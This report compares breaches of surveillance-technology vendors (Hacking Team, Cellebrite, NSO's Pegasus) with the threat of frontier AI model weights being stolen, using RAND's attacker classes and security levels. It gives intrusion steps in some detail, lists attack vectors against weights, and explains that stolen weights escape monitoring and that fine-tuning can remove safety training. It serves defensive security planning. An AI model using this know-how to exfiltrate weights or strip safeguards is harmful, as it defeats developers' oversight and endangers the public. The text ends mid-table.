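# What breaches of surveillance technology vendors teach about securing frontier model weights

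## Exploits, model weights and the RAND security levels

Surveillance vendors are companies that sell spyware, phone-unlocking tools and exploits, mostly to governments. Much of their valuable property is in small digital files, and outsiders and employees have been stealing copies of those files since at least 2014. Companies that build frontier AI models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time, have a comparable asset in model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The vendors' losses are therefore public examples of how private companies lose files that states want.

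### What surveillance vendors sell, and to whom

Spyware gives its operator remote access to someone else's phone or computer, including stored messages and the microphone. Phone-unlocking tools, which the trade calls digital forensics, extract much the same material from devices that police have seized. A government without hackers capable of building spyware can buy it. *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023) describes the product as a package of software, upgrades, training and continuing technical help.

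Feldstein and Kot counted at least 74 governments, 44 autocracies and 30 democracies, that contracted for spyware or digital forensics between 2011 and 2023. Fifty-six of them bought from firms based in Israel or connected to it, such as NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware, and Cellebrite, which makes phone-unlocking tools. The count relies on press coverage, and Feldstein and Kot warn that journalists may have overlooked less famous vendors. More recently, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the number of countries that have bought commercial intrusion software at around 100, up from 80 in 2023, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026).

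Small spyware shops and exploit brokers form a second tier behind the well-known firms. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) calls brokers and resellers essential connectors in the supply chain. An exploit can pass through several companies before anyone uses it, and someone can steal it from any of them.

### Why an exploit can cost millions of dollars

All large software contains flaws, and some let an outsider do things the device's owner never allowed. An exploit is code that uses such a flaw to gain access. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, or an exploit for such a flaw. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to fix the flaw. Once the maker issues a fix, the exploit stops working on every device that installs the update.

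The most expensive exploits are "zero-click": they take over a phone without its owner opening a link or a file. A single flaw rarely suffices for this any more. Phone makers have put barriers between the parts of the system, so an attacker needs a chain of exploits, one to get in and others to get past each barrier. Several of the chains that Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, examined for Google used three or more flaws. Their team tracked 90 zero-days that attackers used during 2025. For the first time since the team began tracking, it traced more of them to surveillance vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. (The 90 are only the ones that somebody caught.)

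Brokers publish price lists that give a rough idea of what exploits cost. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* describes Crowdfense as a high-end broker in the United Arab Emirates that buys zero-days and sells them to institutional clients. Crowdfense offers up to $7 million for a zero-click compromise of an iPhone and up to $5 million for Android, ForkLog reported. A Russian broker, Operation Zero, has offered up to $20 million. These figures are maximum advertised offers, not records of sales, and brokers may pay more than they advertise. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero's chief executive thought his competitors were doing so. Red Hot Cyber attributes the rise in prices to growing demand and to devices that have become harder to hack.

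Scarcity of skill only partly explains high exploit prices, because a researcher could also report the flaw to the software's maker for a reward. Those rewards are far smaller: Google's record as of 2022 was $605,000 for a chain of five Android flaws, about an eighth of Crowdfense's top Android offer. The broker pays the difference to keep the flaw secret from the maker, so that it stays unpatched and the client can keep using it. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) explains that a zero-day has value because buyer and seller assume nobody else knows about it. A buyer can use one exploit against many targets, but each use risks detection by a defender.

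A thief who copies an exploit gains a working weapon, and the owner's copy may then stop working at any moment because the owner no longer controls who uses the exploit or how carelessly.

AI is now making the same assumption of secrecy less reliable. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW used a publicly available OpenAI model to build a three-flaw exploit chain for Chrome in six days, and puts the chain's value at $250,000. Google has since fixed all three flaws. If one team can find a flaw that quickly, so can another. D'Antoine proposes the term "half-day" for an exploit that the software's maker does not yet know about, in software that AI models are searching heavily. Such an exploit still sells, but its useful life is shorter and less certain. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation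 Trends in the AI Era* (2026) likewise found that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws. Public price lists may lag well behind these changes.

### What a thief gets with model weights

A language model is a very large collection of numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers, using an enormous body of text, until the model produces useful output. This process is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are now old, and the figures exclude staff and infrastructure.

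A thief who copies the weights avoids the costly part of making the model, and running a finished model is cheap by comparison. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Besides the weights, the thief needs suitable hardware and the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers fit together. The architecture contains much less information than the weights but is harder to keep secret, because many engineers have to know it and one of them could remember it. A thief might also work out part of it from the weights.

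The stolen copy is also outside its maker's control. Customers normally send requests to the company's servers, where the company can watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone who runs stolen weights on their own machines never contacts those servers. The model may still refuse dangerous requests because its maker trained it to, but that training adjusted the same numbers the thief now holds. Fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) can adjust them again and remove the safeguards. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, made these points about monitoring and fine-tuning in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*.

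Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights lose their value once a better model comes out. Nevo said it depends on the thief. For a country trying to catch up economically, an ageing model is worth less each month, although the theft might still save it years. But a newer model makes no difference to somebody who wants to do one terrible thing that the stolen one makes possible.

### How the two assets compare

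Exploits and model weights are both files that private companies spend heavily to make and that can be copied for almost nothing. A thief takes only a copy, so nothing is visibly missing afterward. Both are also dual-use. Police can use an exploit to investigate a murder, and a government can use the same exploit to follow a journalist. A model that finds software flaws can likewise help both defenders and attackers. States want both kinds of file. Governments are the main customers for exploits, and some also steal technical secrets from private firms. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign in which operators linked to China targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code, which could help them find new zero-days.

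Model weights differ from exploits most plainly in size. An exploit is a small piece of code, while frontier weights run to terabytes (thousands of gigabytes) by RAND's estimate. That much data still fits on portable drives, but its size makes an unusual transfer easier to notice or block. A skilled engineer may well remember how an exploit works, but nobody can memorise weights. Stolen weights also do not expire as an exploit does, because their developer cannot disable them with an update.

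XBOW's experiment suggests a more direct connection between exploits and model weights. Anyone who wants exploits has a reason to want a model that can help build them, and a thief who took its weights and removed its safeguards could produce more exploits without a company monitoring its use. How much the theft would add depends on what public models already allow, and XBOW did not need stolen weights for its experiment.

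### RAND's attack vectors

The same 2024 RAND report, by Nevo and five co-authors, is the most widely used account of how someone might steal weights and what it would take to stop them. The researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. A method generally needed a documented real-world use to be listed. The researchers made exceptions when most of the experts who commented thought a new method was likely to appear, or when several experts vouched for attacks that have never become public.

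| Category | Vectors | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a zero-day to take over a company machine |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a hidden backdoor in a login product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy of the file |
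| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distillation: training another model on the target's outputs |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching a network that has no internet connection |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a small device in the office |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with software that the company builds into its own |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or getting an agent hired |

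Most of these are ordinary ways of breaking into an organisation and have nothing to do with AI, which is why the experience of other industries can be informative. RAND also stresses that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights through an unguarded copy stored elsewhere.

### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

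RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), a rough measure of the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class includes the capabilities of the classes below it. Experts scored 38 attack vectors for each class, from 1 (least likely) to 5, on how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection. Eight vectors scored 1 for all three lower classes and higher for at least one of the top two.

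A security level (SL) is the protection a system needs against the attacker class of the same number. The scores guided the choice of measures, with a defence against a given method first included at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use that method. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also done everything in SL1 and SL2. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up study on protecting research know-how, reprints the full definitions, which the criteria below follow.

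| Attacker class | Yardstick for one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: the system can likely stop amateur attempts. |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: the system can likely stop most moderate-effort or untargeted professional attacks. |
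| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less | SL3: the system can likely stop criminal syndicates or insiders. |
| OC4, leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | SL4: the system can likely stop most standard operations by such institutions. |
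| OC5, the same institutions' top priorities | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: one could plausibly claim that the system stops most of these operations. |

The steps between levels are uneven. From OC4 to OC5 the attacker's budget grows a hundredfold, while RAND's description of the matching security level weakens from "can likely thwart" at SL4 to "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and said in its summary that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take around five years to develop and deploy.

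The upper levels are also where the experts agreed least. They largely converged on SL1 and SL2. On SL4 and SL5 opinions ran from the view that the SL3 measures would already be enough against everyone to the view that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A claim to have reached SL2 thus rests on something close to professional consensus, while a claim to have reached SL4 rests partly on whose opinion one takes. (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to keep these apart from a second scale that they built for know-how.)

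An insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee, contractor or manager, who misuses it. RAND places insiders in OC3, the middle of its scale, alongside criminal syndicates. It says they have "significantly less resources and expertise" than a syndicate but "significant access to sensitive organization resources", and gives the example of a senior member of the research team. It groups the two because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures overlap only in part. RAND states that the SL2 threat model "does not include insider threats", and calls them "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level". A company can therefore meet SL2 in full and have no particular protection against its own staff. SL3 does not cover every insider either. An employee whom an intelligence service recruits, equips and directs is part of an OC4 or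 OC5 operation, because those classes include human intelligence work.

Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a calculation to show why it matters how many people can read the weights. Suppose 50 employees can read them, and the chief executive is 98% sure of each one that he or she will never steal them. If the employees decide independently, the chance that none of them ever steals the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Nevo doubted that any chief executive knows 50 people well enough to be 98% sure of each one.

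## Gamma Group in 2014 and Hacking Team in 2015: break-ins by one outsider

As far as anyone has shown, the earliest well-documented thefts from surveillance vendors involved no insider. In 2014 an intruder using the name Phineas Fisher broke into Gamma Group, the maker of the FinFisher spyware, and published its files. A year later Fisher claimed responsibility for a much larger leak from Gamma's main competitor, the Italian company Hacking Team. Nobody has publicly identified Fisher, and Hacking Team's founder accused five former employees.

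### Gamma Group

Fisher publicised the Gamma theft through a Twitter account that parodied the company, and leaked customer lists, price lists, support documents and source code. Isosceles' *Phineas Fisher, Hacktivism, and Magic Tricks*, a technical review of Fisher's break-ins, finds no clear financial motive or connection to a state, although it acknowledges some debate about this. Fisher claimed to be an activist.

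A few months later Fisher published a guide to their own methods. Fisher first checks for services that a company has exposed by mistake, unchanged default passwords, and known but unpatched flaws, and looks for a new flaw only when those easier options fail. Hacking Team therefore had public warning that someone was attacking spyware companies for political reasons, had succeeded against its closest rival and was still free.

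### Hacking Team, and how anyone knows what happened there

Hacking Team, based in Milan, sold spyware called Remote Control System to police and intelligence agencies. Before the break-in, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had traced the product to government customers in 21 countries. The leaked files confirmed all 21 and added others.

Most public knowledge of the method comes from Fisher's second guide, published in April 2016, which describes this break-in. The technology news site Motherboard warned at the time that nobody could verify all of its details, because neither Hacking Team nor the Italian authorities had disclosed anything. Motherboard's 2018 article *Hacking Team Hacker Phineas Fisher Has Gotten Away With It* draws on sealed court documents for the dates, the entry point and the connections between the company's networks. The documents provide a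 partial check on Fisher's account. They match its general course but make the first step look easier than Fisher did.

### The way in

Fisher ruled out phishing (tricking an employee into opening a malicious link or file) because Hacking Team's staff helped governments do this and would probably have recognised the attempt. Fisher also could not use someone else's earlier break-in. Criminals who infect computers in bulk already have access to many large companies, but Hacking Team was small and Fisher found no such access, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Details How He Infiltrated Hacking Team*.

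The company had also connected very few systems to the internet. ITPro's *Anatomy of a hack* lists them: the mail software, the software behind the website, a spam filter and two VPN appliances, which let staff reach the office network from elsewhere. Fisher chose one of the appliances and took two weeks to find a flaw that gave complete control of it. Fisher then spent about a week preparing, because a crash might have prompted an employee to investigate. Fisher also planned to use the exploit only once, so that defenders would be less likely to discover the flaw.

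These outer defences were the best part of Hacking Team's security. They blocked the easier methods in Fisher's first guide, and the intruder needed roughly three weeks of skilled work to enter the network.

Fisher called the flaw a zero-day and withheld the details, saying it was still unpatched in April 2016. The court documents instead describe the entry point as an out-of-date firewall and VPN system, still running although the administrators had already installed a newer one. According to a leaked email, the old system stayed on for "a couple of exceptions", and a former employee told Motherboard that only one person was still using it. Another former employee said the company's founder and chief executive, David Vincenzetti, "couldn't be bothered to install a software update". Isosceles adds that the appliance later turned out to be vulnerable to Shellshock, a flaw in widely used software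 that had been public since September 2014.

Both versions can be true if Fisher was the first to notice that this appliance contained a flaw already known elsewhere. They still conflict on whether an update would have helped, because Fisher implied that no fix existed, while the second former employee implied that one did. In either case, switching off the old appliance would have removed this way in, though it would have caused one user some inconvenience.

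### From the appliance to the source code

Fisher entered the network on 22 May 2015 and explored it slowly. Early on, Fisher found a database that required no password and held audio and video of Hacking Team employees, which the company's spyware had recorded during testing. Fisher enjoyed the recordings but had little use for them.

The backups were far more useful. According to the company's documentation, backup storage was supposed to be on a separate network, but a configuration error had left some of it reachable from the office network. In a backup of the email server, Fisher found an administrator's password that still worked on the live machine. That password led to others, including one that gave privileged access, meaning rights to read or change almost everything on the network. One administrator used a weak password, "P4ssword".

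Fisher downloaded the company's emails before trying anything else, since every further step risked detection. On 6 June, according to the court documents, Fisher broke into the two system administrators' computers. The same day, Fisher copied 290 gigabytes, nearly three quarters of the roughly 400 gigabytes that later became public. A transfer of that size should be conspicuous in a small company, yet Hacking Team did not stop the intrusion over the next four weeks.

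Hacking Team kept its source code on a separate, more sensitive development network. Administrators were supposed to walk to another office floor to manage it. To avoid the walk, they installed what the court documents call a "bridge" between the development network and the commercial one, and worked remotely. Fisher recorded an administrator's keystrokes to collect his passwords, and reached the development network on 21 June.

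A former employee told Motherboard that without the bridge Fisher "would have never arrived at the internal dev network". This is one person's judgement after the fact, and an intruder who controlled the administrators' computers might have found another route. But the dates give it some support. Fisher controlled those computers for 15 days before reaching the source code, but copied most of the other files on the first day.

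Fisher took the source code on 4 July. At 3:15 a.m. Italian time on 5 July, Fisher offered the stolen files to the public from Hacking Team's Twitter account, which Fisher had taken over through its password-reset function. De Tomas Colatin's *The Hacking Team Hack (2015)* dates the discovery to the same day. By then, Fisher had been inside Hacking Team's network for 44 days, and estimated the work at about 100 hours.

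### Why the inner defences failed

Hacking Team had planned a considerably safer network than the one Fisher found. It had designed separate networks for its backups and its source code, but the backups weren't isolated because of an error, and administrators bypassed the separation of the source code for convenience. The company had also bought a replacement for its old firewall but left the old one running beside it.

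Detection also failed, although Fisher was not especially stealthy. Isosceles notes that Fisher's methods inside the network leave log entries that defenders commonly associate with attacks. Fisher said that most of the time nobody watches closely enough to notice, or to notice in time. One former employee told Motherboard that an administrator whom Fisher had caught playing video games did not notice the intrusion for weeks.

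The witnesses disagreed about whom to blame. The same former employee put most of the blame on the administrators but said Vincenzetti had the "ultimate responsibility". Marco Valleri, then the chief technology officer, told investigators that the company had neglected its internal security in favour of business needs. Daniele Milan, the chief operations manager, said the company did not want too much security because it would slow software development, and that nobody had the job of updating software.

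Valleri and Milan had an obvious interest in describing the problem as company-wide rather than personal. But their explanation fits the old appliance and the bridge, both of which the company had left in place because removing them would have inconvenienced somebody. It also suggests that Hacking Team's skill at attacking other people's computers did little to protect its own. The staff could recognise a phishing email, but nobody had the dull, continuous job of maintaining the network.

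### Criminals and spies pick up the exploits

The archive included exploits for several unpatched flaws. SecurityWeek lists targets in Windows, Microsoft Office and Adobe's Flash Player, a browser add-on that many websites then required. The Flash exploits spread fastest because criminals could distribute them through existing exploit kits, which are packages that try a set of exploits against people who visit a web page. A kit's operator only has to add a new exploit to the set.

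Virus Bulletin's *Little sympathy for breached Hacking Team* (2015) reported that three exploit kits included the first leaked Flash flaw before Adobe had issued a fix. The number had reached six by 13 July, according to *Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits* (Patricia, 2015), a post for the security company F-Secure. F-Secure saw Flash attacks rise from 6 July, the day after the leak. Attacks began to fall about two days after Adobe released its patch on 8 July, but rose again after researchers identified two more Flash flaws and criminals added one of them to a kit. Trend Micro's *Hackers-for-Hire Hacked, Exploit Kits Get Updated with Leaked Zero-Day* found that at least one kit was spreading CryptoWall 3.0, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment.

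Espionage groups were about as quick. SecurityWeek reported that on the day Adobe patched the two later flaws, researchers at the security company FireEye noticed that attackers had used one of them against organisations in Japan. In *The Italian Connection*, written for the nonprofit security organisation Shadowserver Foundation, Moran and Koehl (2015) followed two of the leaked Flash exploits. They concluded that an unknown party had built at least two tools for generating attacks from these exploits and had shared them with several espionage operators believed to be in China. If so, most of these operators did not need to search the archive themselves, because someone else had turned the exploits into usable tools within weeks.

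Publishing the exploits also shortened the time they were useful. Adobe learned of the first flaw from the leak and released a patch three days later. A thief who kept the archive private could have kept using the exploits until someone else found the flaws, and Hacking Team might never have known. The first week after the leak was therefore unusually busy, but it may understate the harm a quieter theft would have done over a longer period.

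### The spyware code

A patch could not do the same for the spyware. De Tomas Colatin estimates that about 80% of its source code became public, and anyone could then download that code and build on it.

New versions did appear, but many came from Hacking Team itself, which went on selling the product even though its targets could read the source code. WeLiveSecurity (2018), the research site of the security company ESET, described samples created from September 2015 onward. They differed only slightly from versions made before the leak, and at least one carried a valid digital certificate that was new to researchers. Such certificates help software pass as legitimate. ESET's researchers traced the samples to a single group, which they identified as Hacking Team's own developers, although in principle anyone who read the leaked code could have made them. Their conference paper, *From Hacking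 Team to hacked team to...?* (2019), reports detections in 14 countries at the beginning of 2018 and describes the targeting of diplomats in Africa.

The clearest case of someone else reusing the leaked code appeared four years after the leak and became public a year later. It involved firmware, the software built into a computer's circuit board that starts the machine before its operating system loads. Spyware hidden there survives reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the hard drive. Hacking Team had written a tool of this kind, called VectorEDK, and the leak included its source code.

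In October 2020 the Russian security company Kaspersky published *MosaicRegressor*, an analysis of several suspicious firmware images. Their malicious components were based on VectorEDK with minor changes, except for one that the attackers had mostly written from scratch. Kaspersky found the modified firmware on the computers of two victims, infected in 2019. Both victims were among several dozen diplomatic bodies and non-governmental organisations in Africa, Asia and Europe that had received other parts of the same spyware between 2017 and 2019, all of which had some connection to North Korea. Kaspersky attributed the attacks to a Chinese-speaking group and linked it, with low confidence, to a known family of hacking groups.

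Kaspersky found only two infected machines and had seen no earlier use of VectorEDK outside the leak. But this was only the second publicly known case of attackers using malicious firmware of this type, so few groups had shown that they could build such a tool. In a separate statement, Kaspersky judged that the leaked code had most likely let the attackers build their firmware with little effort and less risk of exposure. Kaspersky could not determine how the firmware got onto the machines. One possibility was physical access, the method that Hacking Team's leaked manual describes.

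Fisher expressed no regret about such reuse. "The threat is all the government hacking tools that are still secret", they told Motherboard in 2018.

### The case against the former employees

A few days after the leak, a Hacking Team spokesperson attributed it to sophisticated criminals or perhaps a government. Vincenzetti pressed charges against five former employees who he believed had plotted to destroy the company after leaving it. By 13 May 2015, nine days before Fisher got in, Hacking Team had already hired private investigators to find out whether two former employees had stolen company secrets.

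Vincenzetti cited as evidence two attempted attacks from internet addresses in Malta, where Alberto Pelliccione, one of the five, ran a security company called Reaqta. The judge concluded that one of these connections had gone the other way, with somebody inside Hacking Team connecting to Reaqta's network the day after the attack. Motherboard describes this as a clumsy attempt to plant a trail leading to Pelliccione.

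Investigators also traced the bitcoin that had paid for Fisher's rented servers to a man in Nashville, who told reporters he had nothing to do with the hack, according to Associated Press' *Italian prosecutors seek to shelve Hacking Team breach case*. Fisher later told Motherboard that they had stolen the man's bitcoin by breaking into the website that sold it. In December 2017 the Milan prosecutor asked a judge to end the investigation, as Motherboard reported that month. The judge agreed in July 2018, calling the theory about the former employees "completely groundless" and the hacker's motives "certainly political and ideological".

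Investigators had good reason to start with former employees, who knew the company and in some cases had left on bad terms. But the route they found the intruder had taken does not fit a former employee well. Somebody who had recently worked there would probably have known about the bridge, and would have had little reason to spend six weeks working towards the source code from an old appliance at the edge of the network. After three years, the investigators cleared the five men but had not established who Fisher was.

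### Memento Labs

The leak did not put Hacking Team out of business, although Fisher had hoped it would. The company was still operating when Fisher published the second guide, and WeLiveSecurity mentioned reports of its apparent financial recovery in 2018.

In April 2019 the businessman Paolo Lezzi took over Hacking Team and merged it into a new company, Memento Labs. Unnamed Saudi investors, whom Lezzi said he had never met, owned 20% of it, and Vincenzetti stayed on as an informal adviser, according to BREAKERMAG's *New Owner’s Plan for Hacking Team* (2019). Osservatorio Nessuno's *MementoLabs S.r.l* lists the parent company as InTheCyber Group, of Lugano, Switzerland. In a letter answering questions about possible misuse of the company's technology, Lezzi (2021) wrote that he had no contact with Hacking Team before the acquisition and could not comment on its conduct.

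Memento Labs lost several important employees early on, which slowed work on new products, according to Motherboard's *Hacking Team Founder*. The same article reports that Vincenzetti declared Hacking Team dead in an online post more than a year after the takeover.

The successor, Memento Labs, eventually produced new spyware called Dante and presented it in 2023 at a closed conference for police and intelligence agencies. In October 2025, Kaspersky (2025) linked the company to a new wave of espionage. Its researchers had been investigating a group that attacked Russian media outlets, universities and government bodies through a zero-day in Google's Chrome browser. The investigation led them to Dante in other attacks on organisations in Russia and Belarus, though they did not find it in the Chrome campaign itself. This was the first documented use of Dante, according to The Record's *Italian-made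 spyware spotted in breaches of Russian, Belarusian systems*. Kaspersky could not establish who had commissioned the operations or whether Memento Labs knew about them.

Ten years after the business lost its emails, customer list and most of its source code, it still existed under another name and had a new product. The leak was plainly expensive, but it is hard to say how much of the later trouble it caused, because the business also changed owners and people left.

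### What class of attacker this was

On RAND's scale of operational capacity, Fisher fits best in OC2, which covers one capable hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000. Preparation took about three weeks and the intrusion a little over six. If Fisher prepared full-time, the total was about 220 hours, including 100 hours of work inside the network. Fisher found the crucial flaw without buying an exploit, and the known running cost was rented servers, which Fisher paid for with stolen money. RAND's name for the class, "professional opportunists", describes Fisher poorly, because Fisher chose the target for political reasons and prepared carefully, but motive is not one of RAND's criteria.

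The attack could arguably be rated OC3, a level at which outside attackers have ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. Italian investigators described Fisher as part of "an organization", and De Tomas Colatin notes that the inquiry never settled how many people carried out the attack. The figure of 100 hours also comes from Fisher, who wanted to show that one person can defeat a rich company. The court documents limit the time inside the network to 44 days but don't establish how many people were involved. Still, no step that the press has described required a team. The hardest step, finding the flaw, took one skilled person two weeks in 2015 and would probably take less time now.

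SL2 protection would not necessarily have stopped Fisher, even as an OC2 attacker. RAND defines SL2 as likely to stop most professional attacks that are untargeted or involve moderate effort, but Fisher spent about nine weeks on a single company.

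## Cellebrite and Pegasus: tools in customers' hands and tools on the vendor's servers

In 2016 a hacker took about 900 gigabytes of data from Cellebrite, the Israeli maker of phone-unlocking tools, more than twice the size of the Hacking Team leak. Cellebrite's police customers receive the tools and run them on their own premises. NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware infects phones remotely, kept the most valuable part of its product on servers it controlled. The two arrangements expose different things to theft, and AI companies make a similar choice when they decide whether to distribute a model's weights or only sell access to the model.

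### What the hacker took from Cellebrite

Cellebrite's main product was a laptop-sized device that copied messages, emails and call logs from thousands of phone models. Motherboard obtained data stolen from the company and reported in January 2017 that it contained customer information, databases and a large amount of technical material about the products. Its reporters checked email addresses from the data by trying to open accounts with them on Cellebrite's customer site, and most were already in use.

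At least part of the data seems to have come from the servers behind that site, where customers downloaded new software versions. Cellebrite said someone had gained access to an "external web server" holding an old backup of its licence database. The company had already moved to a new accounts system, but the backup still held customers' contact details and the hashed (scrambled) passwords of those who had not yet moved. Hacking Team had made a similar mistake a year earlier. Fisher found a working administrator password in a backup that should have been out of reach. RAND's list of attack methods includes finding a second, less protected copy of a file, which a forgotten backup can easily become.

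Cellebrite mentioned only the loss of contact details and passwords, and said it was still investigating. Motherboard also saw device logs and what appeared to be evidence files from seized phones. Customers may have sent these files to Cellebrite for technical help, but this is a guess. If the files were real, Cellebrite held some of its customers' most sensitive data even though it shipped its product to them.

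Cellebrite made its statement only after Motherboard told it about the breach, and file dates suggested that the hacker had taken some of the data the year before. The company may therefore have missed the theft for weeks or longer. The hacker said that a few people had been trading access to Cellebrite's systems in private chat rooms, and that this would have stayed secret if Western governments had not recently changed their stance on surveillance. VICE's *After Cellebrite Breach, Hacking Team Lashes Out Against ‘Vigilante Hackers’* compares the hacker to Fisher, another intruder with political motives. If the hacker's account is true, the public learned of the breach because one of the people with access wanted publicity. Thieves who want to use or sell what they take have reason to keep quiet, so the known cases probably overrepresent activists.

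In February 2017 the hacker released files said to be Cellebrite's tools for Android phones, BlackBerrys and older iPhones. Cellebrite replied that the files were part of the package it distributed to customers and contained no source code. This was a fair defence, but it also points to the weakness of shipping tools to customers. Every customer has a copy, and the vendor cannot guard the premises of every police force that buys one. Encryption and licence checks make a copy harder to take apart, but they have to work on a machine that somebody else controls.

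### The part of Pegasus that NSO kept

Poland's government, then led by the Law and Justice party, bought Pegasus in 2017, and the country's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau ran it. Prosecutors say the authorities used it on 578 people up to 2022. The targets included the party's political opponents. The party maintains that it used Pegasus only with court approval and against legitimate suspects, according to Notes From Poland's *Israeli producer had access to data harvested by Poland using Pegasus spyware* (2026). After a change of government, prosecutors opened an investigation, and experts from the Internal Security Agency examined how the system worked.

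On 12 October 2026, the prosecutors published the experts' main findings, including that the Bureau did not fully control the system it had bought. The maker had kept "exclusive control" of the server module that infects phones, according to the prosecutors, quoted in *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government* (Smalley, 2026). The Bureau also lacked the passwords to many administrator accounts, so it could not fully check how the system sent and stored data.

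Węgrowski (2026) reports in *Pegasus poza pełną kontrolą CBA. Nowe ustalenia ABW i mocne słowa Tuska* that data collected from phones left Poland through servers around the world managed by NSO, the maker of Pegasus. NSO also maintained the system remotely. During maintenance, surveillance continued and NSO could change the software and its settings.

The experts concluded that NSO had the technical ability to reach the material but did not establish that it had ever done so. Prime Minister Donald Tusk went further, writing in December 2026 that NSO "had full access" to the collected information. *NSO Group had 'full access' to data collected through spyware* (Smalley, 2026) contrasts his claim with the prosecutors' more limited finding. Tusk was himself a target and is a rival of the party that bought Pegasus, so he has reasons to state the case as strongly as possible. The justice minister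 confirmed the technical ability in parliament but did not say whether NSO had used it, according to *Pegasus scandal in Poland* (Monroy, 2026). A former head of the anti-corruption service denies that anyone in Israel had access, according to The Yeshiva World's *PEGASUS CONTROVERSY*.

NSO has long denied having any such access. In 2024, when WhatsApp argued in a lawsuit that NSO operated the spyware itself, a spokesperson replied that the system was "operated solely by our clients" and that NSO's employees could not see the intelligence it gathered. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) quotes this reply and notes that NSO did not respond to questions about Tusk's December statement. Amnesty International told Starks that NSO's internal documents show the company running the servers that deliver Pegasus and relay its data, and monitoring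 customers' systems. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab told Smalley that documents from the WhatsApp case also support the Polish claims.

Part of NSO's denial is consistent with these findings. Customers could have chosen the targets and read the results while NSO ran much of the system in between. NSO's claim that it had no access at all is harder to accept, because a company that can change the software on a live surveillance system can probably give itself access to the data. The evidence that NSO could make such changes is fairly strong and comes from several sources. We don't know whether anyone at NSO looked at the data.

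### What central hosting protects and what it concentrates

NSO's arrangement protects the exploits because a customer who never holds them can't copy them, resell them or lose them in a burglary. If the Polish experts are right, an officer at the Bureau could have leaked targets' names but would have had no infection server to copy exploits from. NSO could also replace an exploit for all its customers at once when the flaw it used was patched.

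Hosting also lets a vendor enforce limits. Tusk said that Poland's contract ruled out using Pegasus on phone numbers from Russia, Belarus and North Korea. A vendor that runs the infection server can block those numbers itself, while one that has shipped the whole product must rely on its customers to keep their promise or on restrictions in software they now hold.

The drawback is that many customers' secrets depend on one private company. Tusk was president of the European Council during part of the surveillance, and Smalley points out that access to his conversations could have exposed high-level EU discussions. Scott-Railton warned governments more generally that a foreign supplier may learn whom they are watching. Customers also have little means of checking the industry's assurances, which Amnesty complained that governments must trust without an independent audit. Some of the charges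 in the Polish case concern the use of Pegasus without the required security accreditation.

Central hosting also creates a single target. An intruder who breaks into one police force's Cellebrite system gets the tool as shipped and that force's cases, while one who takes over a spyware company's infection servers might get its current exploits and a view of operations in many countries. The company cannot fully isolate these servers because they have to reach phones over the internet. Hosting also offers no protection against the vendor's own staff. An NSO employee stole the company's software in 2018.

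Some vendors combine the two arrangements. Starks reports that a 2025 Amnesty investigation found evidence that Intellexa, which makes the Predator spyware, could still access its customers' systems remotely. This is arguably the worst combination for customers, who have to guard a dangerous system but cannot keep its maker out.

### How an exploit can escape when someone uses it

Even a hosted exploit must eventually run on the phone it attacks, which belongs to someone else. *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* (Lecigne, 2024) describes attacks on visitors to Mongolian government websites between November 2023 and July 2024. Lecigne's team at Google linked the attacks with moderate confidence to APT29, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. The attackers altered the websites to deliver exploits that stole browser cookies,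 the small files that keep users logged in, from visitors' phones.

The exploits closely resembled ones that commercial vendors had used first:

| Attack | Earlier vendor exploit | How similar they were |
|---|---|---|
| iPhones, November 2023 and February 2024 | Intellexa, September 2023 | The same code set off the flaw, and both used the same supporting tools. |
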